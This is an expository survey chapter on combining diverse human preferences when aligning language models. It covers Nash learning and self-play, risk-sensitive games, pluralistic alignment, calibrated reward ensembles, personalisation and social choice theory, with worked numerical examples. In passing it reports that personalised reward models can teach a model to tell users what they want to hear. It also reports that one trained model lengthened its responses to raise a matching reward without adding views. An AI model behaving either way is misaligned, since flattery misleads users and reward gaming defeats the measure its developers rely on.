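Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, developed a method for training language models on this principle. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes its two stages. First, developers train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a random person prefers the first response. Because it compares pairs, it can represent a cycle. With unlimited data, its predictions also don't depend on how often each response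 appears in the comparisons, unlike a reward model's scores.

The second stage is a game between two policies, π and π′. Each generates a response to the same prompt, and the payoff is the probability that a random person prefers the response from π. Training looks for the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that the equilibrium policy is the maximal lottery if people choose at random between responses they like equally. Training towards this equilibrium is the game-based method with the lowest possible worst-case distortion.

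Developers can't solve the game exactly over every possible text, so they approximate the equilibrium by self-play, in which the policy's opponent is a copy of itself. The policy generates several responses, the preference model estimates how often each would beat the policy's other responses, and training makes the frequent winners more likely. These win rates are Borda scores computed against the policy's own current output.

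In the three-response example, a policy that starts with equal probabilities first learns to favour B. If a response compared with itself counts as a draw, B wins 63% of comparisons, A 57% and C 30%. As C becomes rarer, B has fewer easy wins against it. Once C makes up less than 20% of the output, A has a higher win rate than B, and further training moves the policy towards always giving A.

Self-play can cycle when majority preferences do. A policy that mostly gives X learns to give Z, which beats X, then Y, and then X again. With suitable updates, the average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium, but the latest policy may not, and storing many versions of a language model takes a lot of storage space. Nash-MD, an algorithm by Munos and colleagues, avoids the need for averaging by using a blend of the current policy and the starting policy as the opponent. Munos and colleagues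 prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty. After T updates, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8 / (β² · (T + 1)), which is 0.1 after about 8,000 updates at β = 0.1. The proof assumes that training can adjust each response's probability separately.

Some later versions let the players move in turn. According to *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), the second policy receives the first one's response before producing its own. In that paper's own method, the second policy searches for alternatives that expose disagreement between several preference models, rather than between people. Training then steers the first policy away from responses that are easy to exploit in this way.

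### What the KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty, each player's payoff falls as its policy moves away from the starting policy π₀. Munos and colleagues prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies an equation much like the closed form for RLHF:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(P(y beats π) / β)

The policy appears on both sides because a response's win rate depends on what else the policy produces. The solutions for the three-response example with equal starting probabilities are as follows.

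| β | A | B | C | Group 1's average rating | Group 2's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 37% | 27% | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 64% | 31% | 5% | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.02 | 98.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 | 1 |

The same β keeps the policy closer to the starting policy than in RLHF, because two win rates can't differ by more than 1, while reward scores have no upper limit. The penalty partly protects group 2, but only by preserving some of the starting policy's variety. At β = 0.1, the policy still produces C 5% of the time, although everyone prefers B to C. If the starting policy hardly ever produced B, the penalty would do little for group 2.

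### Results on language models

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the method on data with known disagreement. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to name a favourite colour, and trained it on 2,048 simulated comparisons of "red", "green" and "blue". In their first population, 60% of people rank blue over red over green, and the other 40% rank red over green over blue. This is the three-response example, with blue as A, red as B and green as C.

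The RLHF model almost always answered red, while the self-play model almost always answered blue. Without green as an option, both methods chose blue. In a third population, where the preferences of equal-sized groups formed a cycle, self-play gave each colour about a third of the time and RLHF always gave the same one. The results match the theory, but the experiments used one-word answers and simulated raters.

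Tests on longer texts measure general quality and don't include known groups of raters. In Munos and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the best Nash-MD policy beat an RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons, as judged by Google's PaLM 2. Plain self-play won 48.9%, and other blends of the current and starting policies won between 28.4% and 56.1%. The researchers didn't claim their approach was better, because the two methods relied on different learned models that might differ in quality.

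Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, independently re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization. In each of three rounds, the current policy writes five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o rates these and one response of its own from 0 to 6. The policy then trains with the DPO loss on pairs whose ratings are far enough apart. The table gives win rates against GPT-4o's answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, statistically corrected for response length.

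| Starting model | Before training | Offline DPO | Direct Nash Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 37.0% | 45.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 7.1% | 18.4% |

GPT-4o was also the judge, so the models may have learned its preferences. Tsai and colleagues cite a study in which judges substantially favoured models trained on the judges' own data. Tsai and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. Responses became much longer, with Mistral's average rising from 1,375 to 7,506 characters, and the length correction may not fully remove the effect of length on the results. Llama's result fell by 6 to 10 points when training omitted GPT-4o's responses, omitted pairs from earlier rounds, or used only pairs in which GPT-4o's response won.

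We can learn little about disagreement from the gain over offline DPO. The practical version of the method ranks the responses to each prompt by a single judge's numerical ratings. These rankings can't contain cycles, so this version loses the feature that distinguishes a preference model from a reward model. Its advantage more likely comes from fresh responses and a strong teacher than from a different way of combining people's votes.

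Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, keep the pairwise structure without training the policy. Their method draws 64 responses to a prompt, has a preference model compare every pair, and solves for the maximal lottery over the responses. On 100 prompts from each of three datasets, win rates against reference answers rose from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2, and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback, a set of varied instructions. On summaries, a DPO-trained version of the same model did about as well.

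These increases compare a choice among 64 responses with a single response from the starting model, so any sensible selection method would produce part of the gain. The judge was again a single language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method also needs 2,016 comparisons per prompt, a count that grows with the square of the number of responses. Its theoretical guarantee weakens as the preference model's error grows and as the starting policy gives less probability to the responses that matter. With three equally likely responses and a typical error of 5 percentage points, a rival could still win up to 72.5% of comparisons under the bound.

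### Majority winners and duplicates

If one response beats every other by majority vote, the unpenalised equilibrium gives that response. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that this holds even if the preference model gets the percentages wrong, as long as it predicts the correct winner of each pair. Adding a response doesn't change the outcome if the existing lottery already beats it, so C can't reverse the vote between A and B as it does under the Borda count. But responses inside a cycle affect each other. If Z were removed from the earlier example, X's probability would rise from 50% to 100%.

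Exact duplicates don't affect the other responses, so four copies of Z would share its 30% and X and Y would keep their probabilities. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates can change the lottery no matter how similar they are. Suppose a beats b by 50.1 to 49.9, and someone adds a rewording of b that beats a by the same margin and ties with b. The policy then switches from always giving a to always giving the new version of b. This requires a close vote, so rewording B slightly wouldn't overturn A's 60–40 lead.

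*S-SPPO* (2026) found that near-duplicates can also destabilise self-play training when the judge confidently prefers one of two responses that mean the same thing. It moderates the target win rates for similar responses to prevent this. A Llama-3-8B model trained this way, with no additional human labels, had a length-controlled win rate of 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### The minority in a majority vote

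Munos and colleagues argue that a Nash equilibrium can reflect the diversity of human preferences better than the maximum of a reward. In their example, preferences form a nearly even three-way cycle. The equilibrium gives each response about a third of the time and changes gradually with the sizes of the groups, whereas RLHF always gives one response and switches abruptly to another when the group sizes shift.

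The argument doesn't apply to populations with a majority winner. In the three-response example, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so the unpenalised policy always gives A, which group 2 rates at 1 out of 10. Maximising a pooled reward without a KL penalty would have selected B. Replacing RLHF with Nash learning therefore lowers the response's rating by seven points for each member of group 2 and raises it by five points for each member of group 1.

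The size of the majority doesn't matter. If group 1 made up 51% of the population, the policy would still always give A, but at 49% it would always give B. The equilibrium mixes responses when majorities conflict with one another, not when a minority disagrees with a majority, and even a deeply divided population can have a clear majority winner.

### Risk-sensitive preference games

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that an average win rate doesn't show where a policy fails. In their risk-sensitive preference games, each player maximises a risk measure of its results, such as CVaR or an entropic value, instead of the average. The risk can come from prompts, sampled pairs of responses, groups such as raters or types of harm, or the opponent's responses. The paper focuses on the last of these, because prompts and sampled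 pairs don't change the equilibrium for a given prompt.

In the earlier cycle, for example, X, Y and Z each win 50% of comparisons on average against an opponent that plays the maximal lottery. But against the quarter of the opponent's responses that are worst for each, X wins 40%, Y 35% and Z 30%. A cautious player would therefore shift towards X, whose results vary least from one opposing response to another.

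Horwitz and colleagues prove that self-play with a single policy still works for a broad class of risk measures. If the KL penalty is strong enough relative to the distortion from the risk measure, the game has a unique equilibrium and their algorithm approaches it at a geometric rate. Estimating risk from a small batch of opposing responses causes a systematic error, so they add a second, faster process that tracks the error and subtracts it. With n offline comparisons, the bound on the KL divergence from the true equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For the entropic value, the constant in this bound grows exponentially with risk aversion, so a more cautious policy may need far more data.

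The method was tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for helpfulness and severity of harm. A policy won a comparison only if a language-model judge preferred its response and a separate cost model rated that response safer. The table shows average win rates against eight opponents on the worst eighth of prompts.

| Training objective | Random prompts | Safety conflicts with helpfulness | Most severe harms | Mild harms |
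|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 27.1% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
| Entropic value, stronger setting | 37.1% | 40.3% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
| Entropic value, weaker setting | 30.8% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| CVaR at 25% | 36.8% | 37.2% | 56.5% | 49.4% |
| CVaR at 12.5% | 30.8% | 34.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% |

All four risk-sensitive versions did better on random prompts and on prompts where safety and helpfulness conflict, but only one did better on both types of harmful prompt. Each result comes from 100 samples, and the reported spreads of about 5 to 12 points are larger than many of the differences. In the broader comparison, the risk-sensitive policies scored 1 to 3 points higher on safety than ordinary self-play and were no worse on preference.

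These tests cover prompts on which a policy does badly, but they don't measure whether it serves some people badly. Horwitz and colleagues also want training to avoid divisive responses, but risk aversion about the opponent's responses doesn't achieve this. In the three-response example, A wins at least 50% of the vote against every response, while B wins only 40% against A, so risk aversion makes A look even safer.

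The general formula also allows risk over groups of raters, though the experiments used groups only for severity of harm. Even risk over rater groups wouldn't necessarily help group 2. Suppose the opponent always gives A, and a player judges each response by its win rate in the group where it does worst. B loses every vote in group 1, while A ties with itself in both groups, so the player also chooses A. If the opponent always gave B, the same reasoning would favour B. Without a KL penalty, both are equilibria, so the response the policy settles on can depend on where training starts.

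## Keeping several answers, and giving different people different ones

Risk-sensitive, worst-group and game-based training all produce one policy for everyone. A developer can instead try to preserve several views in the model's output. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to do this. In Overton pluralism, named after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, a model presents the whole range of reasonable views in one answer. In steerable pluralism, it adopts a particular perspective on request. In distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

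In the three-response example, an Overton-pluralistic model would explain both A and B, a steerable one would give whichever fits the outlook named in the prompt, and a distributional one would give A 60% of the time and B 40%. Research has concentrated on steerable and distributional pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that tested at least one of these aims against the views of a specified population. Counting each paper once for every combination of aim and population type it tested, they recorded 18 tests of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable pluralism and four of Overton pluralism.

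### Several views in one answer

To measure how much of the range of views a model covers, researchers first need to know which views people hold. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,208 people in the US on 60 contested questions. Each participant answered three of them in their own words, voted on other participants' statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the responses of eight language models represented their own perspective. The researchers grouped participants by viewpoint, based on their votes. They counted a viewpoint as covered if the people who held it gave the response an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is the average share of viewpoints it covers.

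The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. A response that represented exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.17. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it would raise the score to only 0.69. A second version of the measure weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. The models averaged 0.48, less than the 0.52 that a response would earn by representing only the largest group. The researchers suggest that a high average is difficult to reach in a large group because people who share a viewpoint may disagree about whether a response represents it.

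In an earlier study of the same questions, models with higher coverage tended to seem more politically slanted (a correlation of −0.41). The comparison included only seven models, so this could easily be chance. But coverage and neutrality can conflict in principle, because a bland centrist answer may offend nobody without representing anyone's views. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that a coverage score always rises when a response includes another view, even though in practice one group's view may lower another group's approval, and longer responses are harder to read. Developers also have to decide which views are reasonable, and too generous a standard creates a false balance between strong and weak positions.

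Other benchmarks gather the range of views from existing text. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which extracts individual opinions from public discussions, clusters them, and uses a model to judge which clusters a response expresses. The paper's own measure compares models' output with individual human responses instead of clusters, so it can detect story elements missing from the models' output, such as events and relationships, without a list of categories.

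Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to cover more views without a special prompt. Each model first learned from 16,000 examples to list perspectives and then summarise them. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of up to 1.5 for matching the reference perspectives, up to 0.3 for keeping the listed perspectives distinct, and up to 0.2 for format. A similarity model matched each listed perspective to at most one reference. Dropping this one-to-one rule lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score on prompts with five reference perspectives from 54.6 to 39.4. Without the reward for distinctness, responses kept getting longer during training, which the researchers interpret as a way of raising the matching reward without adding new views.

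| Model | Coverage on the researchers' test set | Coverage on questions from the US study |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to give several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism, which merges the output of several community-specific models | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted to give several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The trained model beat GPT-5.4 only on the first set, whose reference perspectives come from the same source as the training data. A language model wrote those perspectives and people checked them. On the questions from the US study, with a Gemini model as judge, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead, though training still improved the small model by 0.09.

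### Following a stated perspective

A steerable model adopts the perspective a user or developer specifies, such as that of a culture, a school of thought or a profession. Developers can describe the perspective in the prompt, add examples of a group's judgments, or train with a separate reward for each perspective. Sorensen and colleagues also propose benchmarks for steering between objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The tester chooses several weightings of the objectives, steers the model towards each in turn, and adds up the scores. A model with one fixed trade-off does well on only some of the weightings. A simpler multi-objective benchmark reports the score for each objective separately, so readers can apply their own weights.

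A model can respond strongly to a named perspective without representing it accurately. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring how far the model's answers are from the group's real answers, both with and without steering. Suppose 55% of a group supports a policy, and an unsteered model predicts 50%. If naming the group moves the prediction to 90%, the error grows from 5 percentage points to 35. They also recommend testing the model on questions where groups barely differ, because a model that exaggerates those small differences amplifies stereotypes.

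*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models adapt poorly to examples in the prompt, and proposes a further stage of training to improve this. On tasks from sources absent from the training data, models trained this way had a lower loss than the original pretrained models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, but did no better in 29 of 33 free-text comparisons. Much of the benefit may therefore come from restoring an ability that instruction tuning had weakened.

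A model can also make the right decisions for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well models follow different organisations' ways of making decisions. In one domain, models were about equally accurate but differed widely in how closely their decision processes matched the organisation's. A developer who checked only the decisions could not tell which organisation's values a model was applying.

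### Matching a population's answers

Pretraining pushes a model towards distributional pluralism. If 60% of writers answer a question one way and 40% another, a model that can't tell the writers apart minimises its loss by predicting those percentages. Preference training doesn't push the model to match them, and can turn the same split into 98–2 at β = 0.1.

Sorensen and colleagues measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. On survey questions, the distance between the model's answers and those of the US public rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after alignment for Llama 2 13B, from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B, and from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. The US and Japanese publics were only 0.26 apart. *Spectrum Tuning* found a similar pattern in later models. Instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models had worse calibration than their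 pretrained versions in all ten comparisons, while the paper's own method gave the best calibration in nine of 15.

A measure of the overall distance between predicted and actual answers can hide the loss of a minority view. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The prediction misplaces only 10 percentage points, but it completely omits the answer that one person in ten gives.

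The developer must also choose the population. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks whether it should be global users, local communities, experts or marginalised groups, and warns that copying existing distributions may reproduce the inequalities that shaped them. Sorensen and colleagues add that such a model gives a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, unless developers first exclude unreasonable answers.

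In the three-response example, sampling A 60% of the time and B 40% gives group 1 an average rating of 8.0 and group 2 an average of 3.8. The overall mean is 6.32, slightly below the 6.4 for always giving A. Group 2 does better than it would if the model always gave A, but the answer each person gets is random, and people receive their favourite only 52% of the time instead of 60%. Sampling suits uses in which variety matters, such as simulating survey respondents or generating stories. It suits customer support much less well, because a company needs to control what the model tells each customer.

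### Calibrated reward ensembles

Surveys cover few of the prompts that users write, so *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons to learn the spread of preferences. It replaces the single reward model with an ensemble, a small set of weighted reward models. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses a and b, the total weight of the reward models that score a above b equals the share of raters who prefer a. The calibration error ε is the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

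In the three-response example, two reward models are enough to reproduce all three votes exactly. One ranks A over B over C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks B over C over A and has a weight of 0.4. No single ranking can reproduce all three votes, and the best one, which matches the majority on every pair, has an error of 0.107.

A small ensemble suffices for the same reason that a modest opinion poll can describe a large country. Draw k people at random and give each one's preferences equal weight in the ensemble. If a share p of the population prefers a to b, the expected squared error for that pair is

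p · (1 − p) / k, which is at most 1 / (4k)

The limit applies to every pair, so it also applies to the average over pairs, and at least one possible draw must do as well as the average draw. So 25 reward models are enough for an error of 0.01, which means missing a typical vote by about 10 percentage points, regardless of the number of people or prompts. In the paper's theorem, the required number is likewise proportional to 1/ε.

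This argument proves that a good ensemble exists but doesn't show how to find one. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares. They instead approximate one by adding reward models one at a time. The first model learns to predict the vote shares, and each later model learns to predict the remaining error. After adding each model, the method readjusts every model's weight in the ensemble. It needs several raters per comparison but not their identities.

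The researchers trained ensembles of eight reward models, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on four datasets that included MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On new prompts, two to four reward models were already better calibrated than any single ranking could be, and the gains tapered off at around six models. Reward models in the same ensemble also ranked sampled responses differently.

A single ranking is a fairly weak baseline, however. In the three-response example, the pooled Bradley–Terry model's predicted probabilities miss each vote by 18 percentage points, an error of only 0.032. The comparison with a ranking is fairer for policies trained with a small β, because they nearly always give the response with the highest score. The experiments didn't train such policies and tested only how each reward model ranked 100 sampled responses to a prompt.

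A trained ensemble of reward models could serve any of the three pluralistic aims. Developers can train a policy for each reward model, then show the user every policy's answer, let the user choose a policy, or sample a policy according to the ensemble's weights.

The individual reward models in an ensemble need not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half the population ranks P over Q over R, and the other half ranks R over Q over P. Every pair splits evenly, and Q is nobody's favourite. Every pair would also split evenly if half ranked Q over P over R and the other half ranked R over P over Q, but then Q would be the favourite of half the people and the last choice of the rest. An ensemble that matches the pairwise votes could describe either population.

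A calibrated ensemble may also contain views that developers don't want to reproduce. Halpern and colleagues prove that the calibration error stays bounded if developers remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often. The bound is loose, though. One version allows the error to rise from 0.01 to 0.12 after the removal.

### Population-proportional alignment

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) seek a policy that gives each group's preferred response in proportion to the group's size, even if the developer doesn't know the sizes. Their method infers which sizes are consistent with the comparisons.

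Comparisons can reveal what share of people have each response as their favourite. Everyone whose favourite is A votes for A against every rival, so their share can't exceed A's lowest win rate. In the three-response example, the lowest win rates are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C. These limits add up to 100%, as the shares must, so each share equals its limit. In the majority cycle between X, Y and Z, the limits also equal the group sizes. But with P, Q and R, all three limits are 50%, so many combinations of group sizes are possible.

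Kim and colleagues prove that their policy respects unanimous preferences and never penalises a response for gaining support. The most a group can gain by misreporting its preferences also depends on its size, so a tiny group cannot take over the policy as it could under a worst-group objective. A further setting shifts the policy smoothly towards the majority winner, which in the three-response example would move A's share from 60% towards 100%. The researchers tested the method on recommendation tasks and language models.

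### Learning a reward for each person

Proportional sampling chooses between answers at random, but a developer who learns who is asking could choose the answer for each user. If group 1 receives A and group 2 receives B, they rate their answers 10 and 8, and the mean across all users is 9.2. A policy that treats everyone alike can achieve a mean of at most 6.4. Wu and Bodhwani regard personalisation as a separate goal from pluralism, because a system that correctly predicts one user's preferences may still fail to represent disagreement in the population.

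An early method for language models was variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. It describes each person's preferences with a short list of numbers, z, that the system must infer. A network called an encoder reads several of the person's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over z. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so it can score the same response differently for different people. In simplified form, training minimises the average, over draws of z from the encoder, of

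−log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))

plus a multiple of the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal distribution. The first part is the usual logistic loss. The KL term discourages the encoder from memorising individuals and keeps its estimate close to the average when a person's comparisons contain little information.

A new user makes a few comparisons, and the encoder estimates z from them. The quality of the estimate depends heavily on which comparisons the system requests. In the three-response example with error-free choices, one choice between A and B is enough to identify the user's group, but choices between B and C don't help, however many the user makes.

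Related methods limit what the system must learn about each person. PAL (2024) describes a person as a mixture of a few typical preference profiles learned from everyone, so the system has to learn only the proportions for each user. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) replaces the numbers with a readable description of the person's values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also lists Group Preference Optimization, which predicts a group's preferences from a few examples.

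These learned descriptions can predict choices without having a clear social meaning. Wu and Bodhwani advise checking that they remain stable when the data are resampled, work on new questions, and predict better than simple demographic descriptors or a few of the person's earlier answers.

### Overlapping groups and one comparison per person

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) for services that have some information about their users, such as account settings, but only one comparison from each. The developer specifies groups of users in advance. These groups may overlap, so one person could be in both a group for parents and a group for people who work from home.

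Training one policy per group doesn't work when groups overlap, because somebody in two groups can receive only one response. The developer could train a policy for every combination of groups, but ten groups have up to 1,024 combinations, many of which would have almost no data.

For each group, GLHF keeps a probability distribution over responses and a weight. It serves each user a weighted average of the distributions for all the groups they belong to. After the user compares two responses, each of those distributions shifts towards the chosen one. A group also gains weight if its distribution favoured the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the weighted average did. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds of training.

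With enough data, GLHF gives every group the same worst-case distortion bound that game-based training gives the whole population. The bound compares a group's welfare with the best single mix for its members. If almost all of them share a favourite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the distortion approaches 1. The distortion can fall below 1 for a group that contains people with different needs. In the three-response example, giving group 1 response A and group 2 response B results in a distortion of 6.4 / 9.2, or 0.70, for the whole population.

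Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They converted each training participant's ratings into one comparison and used other participants' ratings to measure welfare in six overlapping groups. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 took on 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the average distortion for whichever group fared worst.

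| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with overlapping groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Game-based training | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probabilities, without training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, the population-wide methods improved average welfare but left the worst-off group with a higher distortion than it had with a randomly chosen coffee. Most of GLHF's advantage comes from avoiding this harm, since it lowered the worst-off group's distortion only from 1.12 under random choice to 1.08. The researchers chose the coffee groups after looking at a reserved part of the data, so groups chosen without that information might benefit less. In both studies, the methods selected from a short fixed list, so the results don't show how GLHF performs when a language model writes its own responses.

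The theory explains little of these results. People never made errors in the main experiments, and the worst-case bound is infinite in that case. The paper's separate guarantee about votes is also weak at this sample size. With about 3,000 comparisons, six groups and 95% confidence, another mix could still beat GLHF's by a majority margin of up to 0.85 in the whole population, where 1 means winning every vote. The guarantee rules out nothing for a group that contains a fifth of the people.

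### The costs of personalisation

In datasets such as PRISM, most people supply few comparisons, and some of their judgments are inconsistent. A reward model fitted closely to one person may therefore learn noise in that person's judgments. Using other people's data reduces this risk but makes the estimate for someone with unusual preferences more like everyone else's.

Demographic labels require less data, but they lead to stereotyping. Suppose a label divides the population in half, and group 1 makes up 80% of one half and 40% of the other. The best policy based on the label gives A to the first half and B to the second. This raises the population's mean rating from 6.4 to 7.5, but a quarter of group 2 receives A, which they rate at 1, because other people with the same label like it. A system could avoid much of this harm if users knew its assumptions and could correct them.

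Personalisation also creates a record of what each person prefers. Choices between answers about religion, politics or health can reveal facts that the user never stated. GLHF stores less about each individual than a personal reward model would, but it still requires the user's group memberships, which may be sensitive, in training and whenever it answers.

A personal reward model can learn to reward agreement with the user's opinions. If people tend to choose responses that agree with them, those with opposing opinions make opposite choices, whose effects partly cancel out in a pooled reward but not in a reward for one person. Pooled training can also reward agreement with an opinion stated in the prompt, but a personalised model can tell users what they want to hear even when the prompt contains no opinion.

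Personalising answers could narrow the information people receive over many conversations. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly because extreme personalisation may reinforce existing biases and create echo chambers. The risk depends on what the model adapts. It can adjust length, format and technical level, which often divide raters, without changing the facts it reports. Adapting its factual claims to the user would be much harder to justify.

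### When one answer has to serve everyone

Some responses can't vary from person to person, such as a reply in a group conversation or the text of a public notice. Personalisation also ignores the effects of a response on anyone except the user. The mean of 9.2 in the three-response example assumes that giving A to one person has no effect on anyone else. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, November 2026) compared separate agents with a single shared agent in four simulated settings with common resources, and groups had worse outcomes when each user had their own agent. If agents compete for the same resource, each can act in ways its own user rates highly, while together they leave everyone worse off.

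For shared decisions, Sorensen and colleagues propose jury-pluralistic benchmarks, which estimate each person's utility separately and combine the results with an explicit formula. One family of formulas is

(average over people of u^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α))

where α sets how much inequality matters. At α = 0 this is the mean. As α approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, and for very large α it approaches the lowest utility. In the three-response example, A leads B by 6.4 to 6.2 at α = 0 but trails by 4.0 to 6.0 at α = 1. B wins whenever α exceeds about 0.11. The formula makes the trade-off visible, but it requires ratings that are comparable between people and have a meaningful zero.

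A language model can also write a new response that more people accept. In *Fine-tuning Language Models to Find Agreement among Humans with Diverse Preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked people in small groups to write their opinions on moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model then drafted statements meant to win the whole group's agreement. A reward model predicted how much each member would like each draft, and a welfare formula combined the predictions to choose a draft. More than 65% of the time, participants preferred the best model's statements to the best human-written opinion.

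In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) let participants criticise a draft before the model revised it. In experiments with more than 5,700 people, participants preferred the model's statements to those human mediators wrote, and their views often moved closer together after the discussion.

The rule for choosing between drafts still matters. Suppose the model writes a response D that both groups in the three-response example rate at 7.5. D has a higher mean than A, B or C and wins the Borda count, but 60% of people would choose A over D. A system that picked the majority winner would therefore discard the compromise.

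Agreement also depends on whose opinions the model receives. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out of the input, those members were more likely to reject the resulting statement. Even a widely accepted statement may omit points people still disagree on, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting both how many people approve of it and how many of the original views it covers.

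## Whether preferences should be aggregated at all, and what developers do

The methods above all start from people's judgments of individual responses and differ in how they combine those judgments. Some critics reject that starting point. One group wants models to follow norms that people have agreed on for a particular role, and another wants a fixed minimum standard that popularity can't override. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, can reply that writing such a standard is also a collective decision. The dispute matters in practice because developers now train models on written standards.

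### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue for using social choice theory in a 2024 position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They reason that training one model on many people's feedback always involves some rule for combining it, so developers would do better to choose that rule deliberately. An and Du (2026) make the same point about machine learning in general in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. A loss function acts as an aggregation rule whether or not its designers acknowledge it, as the hidden Borda count in reward models shows. They suggest using the axioms of voting theory to design new losses and audit trained systems.

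However, axioms can rule out bad methods without selecting a good one. Suppose a developer requires a rule to treat everyone equally and never to choose a response if everyone prefers the same alternative. Three rules that meet both requirements give different results in the three-response example. Maximising the mean rating gives A, maximising the entropic value at γ = 1 gives B, and maximising the lowest average rating that anyone receives gives the mix of 25% A and 75% B.

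Adding requirements for an aggregation rule can make it impossible for any rule to meet them all. Arrow studied methods that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He proved that no such method can respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair without regard to the other options, and avoid making one person a dictator. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that setting an AI system's goals through democratic representation runs into similar impossibility results.

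A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi comes closer to selecting a rule. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the usual theoretical argument for aggregating preferences. If every person and the AI system satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and share the same beliefs, and the system respects unanimous preferences, then the system must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the example, A wins if group 1's total weight is above 58%, and B wins if it is below.

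Harsanyi argued separately for weighting everyone equally, because a person who didn't know whose life they would lead should consider each equally likely. With equal weights, Group 1 has 60% of the total, and A narrowly wins. This argument assumes that utilities can be compared between people and that the chooser is indifferent to risk, and both assumptions are contested. Despite these difficulties, developers still can't avoid choosing a rule, but the theory doesn't determine what the rule should achieve.

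### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target, even for a model that serves one person. They point out that raters usually judge responses by a standard, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than by which one they would personally like. On this view, comparisons are evidence about that standard, and RLHF already teaches models the norms of a role, although developers describe it as learning preferences.

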